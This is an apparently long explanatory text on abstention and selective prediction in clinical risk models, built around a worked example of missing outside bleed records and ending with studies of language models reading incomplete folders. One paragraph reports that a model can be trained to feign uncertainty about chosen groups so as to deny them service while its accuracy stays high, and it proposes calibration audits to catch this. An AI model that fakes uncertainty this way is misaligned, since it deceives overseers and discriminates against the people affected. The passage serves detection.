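The answer rate is the share of cases the model answers. The selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which here is the share of answers that are wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines selective risk as E[g × loss] / E[g], where g is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains, so E[g] is the answer rate.

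The table applies this to the worked example, using the model with a missing indicator. The model gives "no bleed" a probability of 95% for patients whose record shows no bleed, 82.5% for those without a record and 70% for those whose record shows a bleed, so "no bleed" is the more likely outcome in all three groups.

| Patients on whom the model abstains | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost if c = 0.1 |
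|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Record shows a bleed | 90% | 700 | 7.8% | 800 |
| Record shows a bleed or is missing | 70% | 350 | 5% | 650 |

The selective risk falls as the answer rate falls, and the cost of abstaining, c, determines where to stop. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that this cost is hard to estimate, so developers often fix the answer rate or the risk instead. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes both methods. The first minimises the risk at a set answer rate, and the second answers as many cases as possible without exceeding a maximum risk.

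### Why a confidence cut-off misses silent gaps

Now suppose nothing marks a record as missing, and the developers trained the model on data that already stored missing records as "no history". The model gives 9,000 patients a 7.8% risk, which is a 92% probability of "no bleed". With a 90% cut-off, it predicts "no bleed" for all of them, including all 2,000 patients without a record, of whom 350 will bleed. It abstains only on the 1,000 patients whose record arrived and shows a bleed, so staff would spend all their review time on complete files.

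Chow's rule works as intended here, but it can't distinguish between the 9,000 patients because the model gives them all the same probability. Raising the cut-off to 93% doesn't help, because the model then abstains on everyone. The usual kind of recalibration doesn't help either. Rabanser shows that rescaling probabilities without changing their order can't improve the choice of which cases to answer.

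If the software starts storing gaps as "no history" only after training, the model gives the 2,000 patients a 95% probability of "no bleed", which is wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities contain large errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each outcome, but that can't distinguish between patients who have the same prediction.

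Some systems also abstain on cases that look very different from the training data, a method called novelty rejection. It would not catch these patients, because files with no history of bleeding are the most common kind in the training data.

A similar problem affects models that predict a quantity, such as days in hospital, and give a range around it. Abstaining when the range is wide helps avoid large errors, but it doesn't help avoid ranges that miss the true value. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) tested this on 18 datasets. The width of the range predicted large errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. It was worse than guessing at predicting whether the true value fell outside the range, with an AUROC of 0.38, because narrow ranges missed more often than wide ones. The study did not look at missing records, but a lost record could easily produce a narrow range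 in the wrong place.

### Two patients with the same risk

Even when gaps are flagged and the model is well calibrated, the predicted probability doesn't show what to do next. Suppose the model gives two patients a 17.5% risk. The first patient's outside record has arrived and shows no bleed, so the 17.5% comes from age and poor kidney function. The second patient's record is missing, and the model gives 17.5% because half of such patients have a 5% risk and half have a 30% risk.

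Chow's rule treats these patients the same way, and a calibration check can't separate them, since 17.5% of each kind will bleed. But a phone call to the second hospital would move the risk of the patient with the incomplete file to 5% or 30%, while the other patient's risk would stay the same. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information could reduce it, and aleatoric if it couldn't. The model should report how much of each there is, because only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to fetch a record.

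### What the record is worth

Whether to make the call depends on what the doctor would do with the answer. Suppose that withholding the blood thinner always prevents the bleed but raises the patient's risk of stroke. Suppose also that, on a scale where a serious bleed is 100 units of harm, withholding is 15. The expected harm of prescribing is then 100 times the risk of a bleed, so a doctor who knows the risk should withhold if it is above 15%.

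| Action for a patient without a record | Cost if no history (5% risk) | Cost if history (30% risk) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe | 5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Withhold | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Get the record, then decide | 5 | 15 | 10, plus the cost of getting it |

Without the record, the doctor's best option is to withhold treatment from all 2,000 patients, with an expected loss of 15 per patient. With the record, the expected loss falls to 10, so getting it is worth up to 5 per patient, far more than the burden of a phone call. Over 2,000 patients, that gain is equivalent to avoiding 100 serious bleeds. For the patient with the complete file and a 17.5% risk, the best action has an expected loss of 15, and a call would add to it.

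An imperfect source can still be worth using. If the second hospital answers only 80% of calls, for reasons unrelated to the patient's history, a call is worth 4. Staff could also ask the patient. If 90% of patients with a history and 90% of those without one answer correctly, asking reduces the average cost to 11.25, which achieves most of the gain with almost no work.

Waiting is also risky, since the patient may have a stroke in the meantime. In *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, an interview study, most general practitioners said they would try to collect missing information before using a model if it was safe to wait.

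The value of fetching a missing record depends on why it is missing. If h is the share of patients without a record who have a history, fetching the record is worth the smaller of 15h and 10 − 10h. The table shows this value for the three causes of loss in the stress test.

| Cause of the loss | Share with a history | Best action without the record | Cost of that action | Value of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
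| Network fault | 20% | Prescribe | 10 | 3 |
| Hurried typing | 50% | Withhold | 15 | 5 |
| Outpatient files stop | 5% | Prescribe | 6.25 | 0.75 |

If a call costs 2, it is worth making in the first two cases but not the third.

Developers who fill the gaps from the records that arrived will undervalue the missing records, because imputation makes those records look less surprising than they are. They would assume that 12.5% of the patients have a history, prescribe to every patient and value the record at 1.9 instead of 5. Since a call costs 2, they would wrongly conclude that calling wasn't worthwhile.

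Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues (2026) study this problem for models that learn which inputs to request, in *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data*. If the training data are missing completely at random (MCAR), the gaps don't affect the estimated value of fetching one more input, but they can make the estimated value of a plan to fetch several too low. MCAR is the easiest case, and the data in the worked example aren't MCAR. The hospital can estimate h better by phoning about a random sample of 200 patients, as in the earlier check for missing records.

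Records can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose two pharmacies each hold a list of a patient's drugs. Half of patients take drug A and half, independently, take drug B. The risk of a bleed is 25% for those who take both and 2% for everyone else. If the doctor learns only that the patient takes drug A, the risk is 13.5%, still below 15%, so the doctor prescribes as before. Either list alone is therefore worth nothing, but the two together are worth 2.5. In *Value of Information Lattice*, Bilgic and Getoor (2014) found on five medical datasets that software that considers one input at a time often tends not to request any, for this reason. Their method looks for the set of inputs that minimises the combined loss from fetching inputs and making wrong decisions. In the pharmacy example, staff could request one list first, and the second only if the first shows the drug.

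These calculations come from value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* applies it to a different kind of uncertainty, calculating the expected loss from developing a model on a limited sample. A larger sample would make the figure of 17.5% more precise, but the doctor still wouldn't know which patients had a history.

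### When nobody knows why records are missing

The hospital may not know h because the gap is new or the outcomes aren't available yet. *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment* (Manski, 2018) deals with a similar problem, in which a doctor can see something about a patient that the risk model doesn't use. Manski suggests working out the range of risks consistent with what is known, then checking whether the decision changes within that range.

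Here the doctor can see that the record is missing. If the hospital knows only that 10% of all patients bleed and that 20% have no record, the risk for patients without a record could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, because none or all of the 1,000 bleeds could be among those 2,000 patients. The range narrows if the hospital can assume that patients with the same history have the same risk whether or not their record is missing. Each patient's risk is then either 5% or 30%, depending on their history, so the group's average lies between those figures.

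Manski's threshold is the loss from treating a patient who didn't need it, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to treat one who did. In the example, the loss is 15 for withholding the drug unnecessarily and 100 − 15 = 85 for failing to withhold it when needed, so the threshold is 15 / (15 + 85) = 15%. If a patient's risk range were 20% to 45%, the doctor should withhold the drug regardless of what is in the record. If it were 1% to 8%, the doctor should prescribe it. In both cases the model can recommend an action without a precise risk, and nobody needs to fetch the record. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* builds a similar idea into the model, which learns not to use a missing input where it wouldn't help.

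The range of 5% to 30% contains the threshold, so the decision isn't settled. Believable further assumptions may help. If staff are confident that patients without a record are at least as likely to have a history as the others, the lower end rises to 8.1%, which still doesn't settle the decision. Knowing that 2,000 of the patients had a serious bleed at the second hospital would settle it, because half of those without a record must then have a history.

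If no such number is available, decision theory has two main rules. The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the loss from an action minus the loss from the best action for the true risk.

| Action | Worst cost | Regret if the risk is 5% | Regret if the risk is 30% | Largest regret |
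|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Withhold | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Withhold from a random 60% | 21 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the doctor must treat all these patients alike, both rules lead to withholding, but they can disagree in other cases. Manski shows that the maximin rule amounts to assuming the highest risk in the range, here 30%, and the minimax-regret rule to assuming the midpoint, 17.5%. If withholding caused a loss of 20 instead of 15, the threshold would be 20%, and the doctor would still withhold under the maximin rule but would prescribe under the minimax-regret rule.

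Maximin is very cautious. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, in a broad class of problems where the data can't settle whether a new policy is better, the maximin rule keeps the old policy whatever the data show. Some French trauma clinicians surveyed by Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* said they do something similar, filling a gap in a risk score with the worst possible value to avoid underestimating the risk. One pointed out that this wastes resources.

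The last row of the table uses a result from Manski (2021), *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*. When treatment neutralises the disease, as withholding does here, choosing at random lowers the largest regret. The right share to treat is (30 − 15) / (30 − 5) = 60%, which cuts the largest regret from 10 to 6. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes the same pattern for trials with missing data, where the minimax-regret rule gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better under every possible set of missing values.

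Most hospitals would find it hard to justify withholding a drug by lottery, and Montiel Olea and colleagues accept that randomising is often impractical. They look for the minimax-regret rule that randomises least often. A lottery would at least let the hospital learn the risk of bleeding on the drug. About 140 of the 800 patients who got it would bleed, a risk of about 17.5%.

Fetching a record is also worth at most 6 on average, whatever share of patients have a history. Its value peaks when that share is 40%. Even a hospital that knows nothing about why records are missing can therefore rule out spending more than 6 to get one.

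### Who bears the cost of abstaining

Abstaining can make a model less fair while making it more accurate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained image and text models on five datasets in which the models tended to rely on misleading cues. One model predicted from X-rays whether a patient had fluid around the lung. Because doctors usually treat the condition with a chest tube, such a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

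Jones and colleagues found that abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets they tested, but accuracy in the worst-performing group rose less or fell. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, answering half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining improved accuracy in all the groups.

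They didn't test missing records, but the model with silent gaps behaves the same way. When it abstains on no one, it is wrong for 8.1% of patients whose record arrived and 17.5% of patients without one. When it abstains on the 1,000 patients with a bleed on file, the error rate falls to 5% for patients whose record arrived but stays at 17.5% for those without one.

Flagging missing records shifts the burden rather than removing it, because the model then abstains on every patient without a record and on one in eight of the others. Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of another have no record, and the groups otherwise resemble the worked example. The model would abstain on 47.5% of the first group and about 21% of the second. If a lender treats abstention as a refusal, people with little credit history are no better off than before.

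If a model abstains more often for groups whose records are missing, forcing equal answer rates would be a poor remedy, because the model would have to guess for people without records or abstain needlessly on others. It is better for the institution to get the missing records at its own expense. The institution should also publish each group's answer rate, how long its undecided cases wait and how they end.

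Abstention can also hide discrimination. Rabanser shows that an operator can train a model to report false uncertainty about chosen groups, and so deny them service, while its overall accuracy stays high. The proposed defence is to audit calibration. If a model reports only 60% confidence for some people but is right about 95% of them, the uncertainty isn't real. The audit requires the software to store the prediction it would have made each time it abstains.

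### When the person does worse than the model

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person does better than the model. Manski (2018) reports that in the studies Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed in 1989, statistical formulas did better than clinicians, even when the clinicians had extra information. Later reviews have mostly agreed. In Allegheny County, screeners investigated fewer reports when they had no score than when the score was low.

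Suppose a doctor deciding alone prescribes to 80% of the patients without a record, not knowing who has a history of bleeding. The average loss is 17, compared with 15 if the model had recommended withholding the drug. So abstaining with no further instructions is worse than making a recommendation based on the average risk. This doesn't justify using a model that mistakes a blank for "no history". The studies compared clinicians with formulas that gave accurate risks for their inputs, and a model that gives these patients a 5% risk doesn't. A doctor who asked the patient about past bleeds would easily do better than that model.

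Learning to defer tries to account for this during training. Chow's rule uses only the model's uncertainty, whereas a system that learns to defer also estimates how well a person would do on each case and hands over those the person is more likely to get right. Jones and colleagues cite several examples of this approach from 2019 and 2020. In the worked example, such a system would compare 15 for the model's recommendation, 17 for a doctor deciding alone, and 10 plus the cost of a call for a nurse who phones the second hospital, and it would choose the nurse.

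Past decisions can mislead a system that learns from them when to predict, fetch the record or abstain. If doctors made most of those decisions with complete files, the data will overstate how well they decide without one. The data also show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. If a patient never got a blood thinner and never bled, the file doesn't show whether the patient needed its protection. A hospital with few examples of doctors handling missing records would do better to write the rule by hand.

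### When staff have too many cases

In the worked example, 10,000 patients arrive over 50 weeks. When gaps are flagged and the cut-off is 90%, the model abstains on 60 patients a week, but only 40 of them have a missing record. If staff can make 20 calls a week and take cases in order of arrival, about a third of the calls will be for patients whose records aren't missing. Staff should rank cases by the value of the record, and the software should recommend the best action without the record for anyone they don't reach. If they call about 20 of the 40 patients and the doctors withhold treatment from the rest, the average cost is 12.5 plus the cost of the calls.

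Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, tried a rule of this kind on 15,727 people who had chest scans to screen for lung cancer. The scans also show calcium in the heart's arteries, which predicts heart disease, but a radiologist has to assess it. Their rule was to get this reading only when the model's 90% range for the person's risk, calculated without the scan, crossed the 5% treatment threshold. This took 55% fewer readings than referring everyone a standard calculator put at intermediate risk. It also led to slightly better decisions, increasing net benefit by 1.14 per 1,000 people (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 2.13).

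That result came from the data used to develop the model, and everyone in the test had a scan. In the rest of the study, the gaps were artificial and either completely random or dependent on a recorded value. When records are missing not at random (MNAR), a range based on the available records could fall entirely on the wrong side of the threshold, and the rule would not trigger a request for the missing record.

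A sudden failure needs a different response. During the network failure described earlier, 160 patients a week have no record, four times as many as usual. Their average risk is 10%, so the best action without a record changes from withholding to prescribing. If the software keeps recommending withholding, the average loss per patient is 15 instead of 10. Staff who can make 40 calls a week should use a few on a random sample of these patients to find out what has changed, and the hospital should fix the connection.

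Someone also has to make sure the calls happen. Veterans Affairs ordered manual checks but had no way to confirm that staff did them, so the hospital's software should keep each case open until someone enters a result.

### What the doctor should see

The screen should name the missing source, give the range of risk and suggest the next step. If it shows only "17.5%", the doctor can't tell a patient with a complete file and a 17.5% risk from one whose risk is either 5% or 30%, depending on a missing record. In the worked example, the screen could read: "The second hospital has not replied about past bleeds. Risk is 5% without a serious bleed there and 30% with one. Ask the patient and phone the records office before prescribing. If neither can answer by tomorrow, withhold the drug."

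Stempfle and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how doctors react to other designs. It showed them a patient with a missing value and three simple models' predictions of severe bleeding after an injury. When the survey filled in the missing haemoglobin level with the average, almost all of the 23 who answered said it made no difference to them. One explained that each patient is unique. Another wanted any filled-in value to be clearly marked, ideally with its uncertainty, so that doctors could compare the predictions with and without it.

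Only 55 clinicians responded to the survey and 20 finished it, so it is weak evidence about doctors in general. It also asked respondents what they thought they would do. Some who felt confident about interpreting a model with a missing value interpreted it incorrectly. A hospital should therefore test its screen on cases where it knows what the missing record says, and count how often doctors choose the right action.

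The range can also help the patient. In the interview study, most general practitioners used a borderline risk score to start a conversation about whether the patient wanted treatment. A range that crosses the threshold should prompt the same conversation, during which the patient may remember the bleed. The software should store what the patient says with its source, as "patient reports a serious bleed", so that the next doctor doesn't mistake it for the hospital's record.

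## Training models to recognise unreliable inputs

The rule for phoning the second hospital depends only on the share of patients without a record who have a history of bleeding. But real files hold many inputs from many sources, and the same missing record may matter greatly for one patient and not at all for another. A hospital with linked data can train a second model, called a selector, to estimate from each file how much harm the missing records could cause.

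### Training on deleted records

Earlier, testers deleted records from linked data to see how a finished model would cope. Developers can also use deletions for training:

1. Collect patients with linked records and divide them into four groups, one each for training the predictor, training the selector, choosing the cut-off and final testing. Keep every version of a patient's file in the same group.
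2. Copy the files and delete whole sources from the copies, such as everything from one hospital, before the software turns the records into inputs.
3. Train the predictor on the full and cut files together, with the missingness pattern as an input wherever the software would flag the gap.
4. Run the predictor on both versions of each file in the second group. Note whether the recommended action differs and how much harm the difference would cause.
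5. Train the selector to estimate that harm from the cut file alone.
6. Use the third group to choose how much expected harm justifies a phone call.
7. Test both models on a kind of loss that they did not see in training.

Suppose the hospital has linked all 10,000 patients in the worked example, and its developers delete records in the same pattern as hurried typing did. The predictor learns a 17.5% risk for patients without a record, so doctors withhold the blood thinner. The full files show that half of these patients had no history and should have received it. Wrongly withholding the drug causes 10 units of harm, so the selector learns that a call prevents 5 units on average, which matches the record's value in the earlier calculation. A selector trained only on whether the action changes would not learn that wrongly prescribing the drug causes more harm (15 units) than wrongly withholding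 it.

Steps 4 and 5 don't use patients' outcomes, which is an advantage when the hospital learns of only some of the bleeds. But they treat the recommendation based on the full file as correct, so the selector inherits any mistakes in it.

The last step matters because the predictor and the selector learn from the same deletions and can fail together. The table shows what happens if hurried typing causes the loss but the developers trained both models on another cause.

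| Loss in training | Action without the record | Selector's estimate of what a call saves | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried typing | Withhold | 5 | 5 |
| Network fault | Prescribe | 3 | 7.5 |
| Outpatient files stop | Prescribe | 0.75 | 7.5 |

If a call costs 2, the selector in the last row advises against calling when a call would help most. Training on an equal mixture of the three causes gives an estimate of 3.75, which is still wrong but high enough to prompt the call. This shows the practical effect of Rockenschaub and colleagues' theorem that the best prediction generally changes when losses depend on hidden values.

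### Why deleting single fields isn't enough

Deleting single fields at random is easier than deleting whole sources, but it gives the model too little practice with patients whose records have lost all evidence of an event. A serious bleed at the second hospital may leave five entries in its records: an admission, a diagnosis code, a transfusion, a low haemoglobin result and a discharge letter. If developers delete each entry independently with a probability of 20%, all five disappear for 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03% of patients, or fewer than one of the 2,000 with such a history. If they delete the hospital's whole file for 20% of patients, all five disappear for 400 of them.

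A predictor trained on scattered deletions learns to use the remaining marks, so deletions rarely change a decision in the selector's training data. The selector therefore learns to treat missing fields as mostly harmless.

In real data, values tend to go missing in groups. Hong and colleagues' kidney disease data covered 28 laboratory measurements for 77,175 British patients. Only 9,505 of about 268 million possible missingness patterns occurred, probably because doctors order many of the tests together. In their simulations, they therefore made groups of inputs go missing together and let a hidden health variable affect both the missingness and the outcome. That is a reasonable model of tests a doctor didn't order, but not of losing a whole hospital's records.

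### Training on errors or on ambiguity

Developers usually train a selector on the predictor's errors. Among the 2,000 patients without a record, "no bleed" is the most likely outcome, and it is right for 1,650 of them. Error labels mark those 1,650 cases as correct, although the predictor had no information about the patients' history. Patients with complete files and a 17.5% risk are labelled as errors just as often, so the selector can't learn which patients a phone call would help. Developers can instead label a case as ambiguous if the evidence was insufficient, even if the prediction was correct.

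Few real datasets have such labels. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) got them from a simulator of giant vesicles, which are cell-sized bubbles of fatty membrane. Two vesicles may be separate or joined by a thin neck, and a flat video often doesn't show the neck. The simulator gave each video an ambiguity level between 0 and 1, which added noise and blurred the evidence of a neck. Videos at 0.75 or above were labelled ambiguous. The selector used these labels only in training, and the predictor never used them.

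One part of the CHASE predictor's network predicts the next frame as if the vesicles are joined, and another part predicts it as if they are separate. If one predicts much better than the other, the evidence is clear. Jhawar and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary ensemble of three networks. They trained a selector for each, either on errors alone or on errors and ambiguity. When ambiguity was included, a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1 and a correct answer on an ambiguous video carried a penalty of 0.62. The table gives averages over ten simulated datasets, with cut-offs set for an answer rate of 80%.

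| Predictor | Selector trained on | Wrong answers among those given | Abstentions that fell on ambiguous videos | Correct decisions, counting abstention on ambiguous videos as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Errors | 4.39% | 35.2% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble | Errors and ambiguity | 4.35% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| Competing explanations | Errors | 4.03% | 41.6% | 68.9% |
| Competing explanations | Errors and ambiguity | 4.58% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

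The ambiguity labels made no difference to the ordinary ensemble, whose outputs apparently carried little information about which videos were ambiguous. With competing explanations, the labels raised the share of well-placed abstentions from 42% to 63%. They may also have raised the error rate slightly, because a selector that abstains on ambiguous videos has to answer some that it would otherwise have rejected as likely errors. In a control test on a related version of the model, shuffled labels did not reproduce the improvement.

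The better choice of training labels depends on what happens after the model abstains. If a nurse can phone for the missing record, it makes sense to train the model to abstain when the evidence is incomplete. If nobody can learn anything more, it is better to train it to abstain when its prediction is likely to be wrong.

Jhawar and colleagues also tested the models on a kind of ambiguity that was absent from training. They held out two kinds in turn, one where the link between the vesicles came and went and one where it showed only briefly. The selector trained on ambiguity still ranked ambiguous videos above clear ones fairly well (AUROC 0.78 and 0.83), while the ordinary ensemble with the same labels was close to guessing (0.54 and 0.56). But at an 80% answer rate, the selector got 10.9% and 13.7% of its answers wrong, compared with 4.6% when the ambiguity was of a kind seen in training.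 Part of the increase may come from the smaller training sets.

Answer rates also drifted from their targets. A simpler version, which abstains when the two explanations fit about equally well, had its cut-off set to answer 80% of cases but answered 59% in one direction and 88% in the other. A hospital that loses a new kind of record could therefore suddenly send its staff many more cases than planned, or far fewer. It should track the answer rate each week and reset the cut-off when the rate moves.

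The evidence from real vesicles is limited. A version of CHASE gave eight correct answers on 11 real pairs and abstained on the other three, including the only separate pair, which it would otherwise have got wrong. Eight correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 37%, and the researchers had seen these cases while developing the method. The study also did not involve medical records. Its labels depend on a noise level that the researchers chose, whereas deleting records from linked files shows directly whether a missing record would have changed the decision.

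### Training the predictor and selector together

In the post-hoc procedure above, developers train the selector after the predictor. *SelectiveNet* (2019) instead trains both in one neural network with three outputs. The first makes the prediction, and the second determines whether the model answers. The third, called the auxiliary head, makes a related prediction for every case, so the network keeps learning from the cases it rejects. Developers discard this head after training.

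A selective model can improve by making fewer errors or by choosing better which cases to reject, as *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) points out. Results that compare whole systems don't separate these two effects. Later studies of classifiers found that selecting cases by the classifier's own scores often works better than using an output trained for that purpose, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from better predictors. In the vesicle simulations, at an 80% answer rate, *SelectiveNet* was wrong on 6.6% of its answers, while an ordinary network with a confidence cut-off was wrong on 4.4%. SelectiveNet was also less accurate when it had to answer every case.

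Researchers can measure rejection alone by fixing the predictor and changing only the selector. Rubi and Katz did this for models that predict a quantity and a range around it. Their method trains two selectors, one to spot ranges that will miss the true value and one to spot poor estimates within the range. On all 18 datasets, the trained selectors chose cases better than a rule that abstains when the range is wide. They closed a median of 87% of the gap between that rule and a perfect selector. The advantage disappeared where the outcome was almost fully predictable. The fixed predictor had been trained alongside the selectors, which may have helped them.

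These results may be compatible. A selector adds little to a classifier whose score already estimates the chance of an error, but it can add a lot to a model that predicts a range, because the range's width doesn't estimate the chance that the true value falls outside it. Missing records are probably closer to the second case, because the predicted probability of a bleed doesn't show whether another record would change it.

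Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above its wrong ones. If the ideal model were right 90% of the time, it could answer 90% of cases without error and decline the rest. They explain that real models fall short of this because some outcomes are unpredictable, the predictor is weak, it ranks cases badly, the sample is small or the data have shifted.

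In the worked example with flagged gaps, the model answers 70% of cases and is wrong on 5% of those. These errors are unavoidable, because the inputs don't show which patients without a history will bleed. If the gaps are silent and the model stores them as "no history", it can reach a 70% answer rate only by also rejecting 2,000 of the 9,000 apparently identical patients at random, and it is wrong on 7.8% of the cases it answers. The error rate is 2.8 percentage points higher because the inputs don't show whose record is missing. In experiments on images and text, Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that used more information about each case substantially improved the ranking.

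Post-hoc selection has two practical advantages for a hospital. *SelectiveNet* needs a new model for each target answer rate, but a hospital with a separate selector can move the cut-off whenever staff have more or less time for calls. The hospital also needs good recommendations for rejected patients whom staff don't reach, and a predictor trained mainly on the cases it answers may do poorly on those patients unless developers keep the auxiliary head after training.

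### Avoiding inputs that are often missing

Another approach is to train the predictor to need fewer of the missing values. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* adds a penalty to the training objective:

prediction error + α × share of cases in which the model uses a missing value

A larger α penalises the model more for relying on missing values. For example, an ordinary decision tree for cognitive impairment began with a brain scan, which 77% of patients hadn't had. The penalised tree began with a cognitive test and used the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom had been scanned. It never relied on a missing value, and its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

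A linear model uses the same weights for every patient, so the penalty removes inputs or reduces their weights for all patients. The table compares ordinary and penalised linear models on four datasets.

| Prediction | Cases using a missing value, ordinary | Cases using a missing value, penalised | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dementia diagnosis | 64% | 12% | 0.720 | 0.684 |
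| Credit risk | 75% | 6% | 0.791 | 0.758 |
| Life expectancy | 63% | 21% | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| High blood pressure | 100% | 0.4% | 0.851 | 0.845 |

The penalty reduced performance only slightly for high blood pressure because the survey measured the same things in several ways, so one input could replace another. It reduced performance more for credit risk. Random forests did better. Their AUROC fell by at most 0.01 and rose on two of the datasets. The researchers were willing to give up some performance, so they chose the model that relied least on missing values among those with at least 95% of the best AUROC.

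This approach works only if other inputs can replace the unreliable one. The paper proves that if values go missing independently and completely at random, a model can't learn when an input will be available. If it uses an input in half of all cases and the input is missing 20% of the time, it will need a missing value in at least 10% of cases. In the worked example, the outside record is the only input. If the penalty removed it, every patient would get a 10% risk estimate and a prescription, and the average harm would be 10 units per patient. A model with a missing indicator withholds the drug from patients without a record, and its average harm is 8 units.

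The Oxford survival model described earlier, MissCVAE, keeps every input and doesn't fill in missing values. It compresses the recorded values and the missingness pattern, then predicts risk over time from both. The parts train together, and the network has to reproduce only the values staff recorded.

Hong and colleagues compared MissCVAE with a model that dropped all incomplete inputs. For chronic kidney disease, that model had a concordance (a version of the AUROC for the timing of events) of 0.61, while MissCVAE had 0.78. Doctors diagnose the disease largely from laboratory tests, so a model that excludes those tests loses most of the relevant information. For deaths, the difference was only 0.01. Both comparisons used missingness patterns that the researchers had withheld from training, much like the final step of the procedure above. Regression imputation also scored 0.78 for kidney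 disease, so the benefit came from keeping the inputs, not from the new architecture. MissCVAE gives a prediction for every patient, so a hospital that used it would still need a selector.

### Silent gaps leave only indirect signs

A selector can use a flagged gap directly, but if the gap is silent, the selector has to rely on something else in the file. Suppose the first hospital's pharmacy records show which patients take iron tablets, which doctors often prescribe after a serious bleed, and that 40% of patients with a history of serious bleeding take them, compared with 5% of those without, whether or not the outside record arrived.

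| Patients with no bleed on file | Hidden history | No history | Risk of a bleed | What a call saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron tablets | 400 | 400 | 17.5% | 5 |
| No iron tablets | 600 | 7,600 | 6.8% | 1.1 |

After training on cut files, the selector can learn to request the record for the 800 patients on iron tablets. It will not request it for the others, because a call adds a loss of 2 and prevents an average loss of 1.1. The others include 600 patients with a hidden history. Doctors will prescribe a blood thinner to all 600, and about 180 of them will bleed. More training data wouldn't help, because nothing in the files distinguishes these patients from the 7,600 who have no history.

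Real files may offer better signs, such as those that predicted low data continuity in Florida. But these signs depend on how a hospital keeps its records, and can change when it changes its software.

The data that hint at a missing record can disappear in the same failure as the record. If the pharmacy feed stops too, all 9,000 patients with no bleed on file look alike, and the selector requests no records. Doctors then prescribe to all 1,000 patients with a hidden history of bleeding, and about 300 of them bleed. Developers can check for this problem by deleting the pharmacy feed and the second hospital's files together in the final test.

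## Language models working from incomplete files

A selector for tabular data receives the same fields for every patient, and if the software flags gaps, it can detect which fields are empty. A language model often reads a folder of free text, such as a referral letter, some clinic notes and a list of drugs. Folders differ in what they contain even when nothing is missing, so to notice a gap the model has to infer that a document should exist.

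Suppose the first hospital in the worked example replaces its risk model with a language model that reads each patient's folder and drafts advice on the blood thinner. The second hospital's letter is missing from 2,000 patients' folders. Some of these folders contain a clue that it is missing, such as a family doctor's note saying "as you know, she spent a week there in March", or iron tablets on the drug list with no diagnosis to explain them. The others don't mention a second hospital and seem complete.

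Free text can also make missing information look like a negative finding. A doctor who writes "no history of serious bleeding" in a clinic note may have asked the patient, or may only have looked through the hospital's own file. If a language model copies the phrase into a summary, the next reader can't tell which. In the worked example, the phrase is true for 8,000 of the 9,000 patients whose files show no bleed, so doctors who occasionally check it will usually find it correct and have little reason to doubt it for the other 1,000.

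### How well models notice missing information

Many systems search the folder for relevant passages, a method called retrieval, and give the model only those. A search nearly always returns something. If the second hospital's letter is missing, a search for past bleeding may return a note about nosebleeds, which is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved passages sufficient if they contain enough information to answer the question. When the passages were insufficient, large commercial models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones, so incomplete text on the right subject was apparently worse than no text.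 Joren and colleagues then combined the model's confidence with a separate judgement of whether the passages were sufficient, and withheld answers that scored badly. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

In some clinical tests, the model can ask for missing information. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations. One program held the full case, and the model under test started with little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, the model could ask a question or give its answer. Telling models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation that they could ask questions made their answers worse. They did better when a separate step estimated their confidence and let them answer only above a cut-off, but still worse than with the full case. A model that is allowed to ask questions therefore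 also has to judge when one is worth asking, which is the calculation the hospital made for its phone calls.

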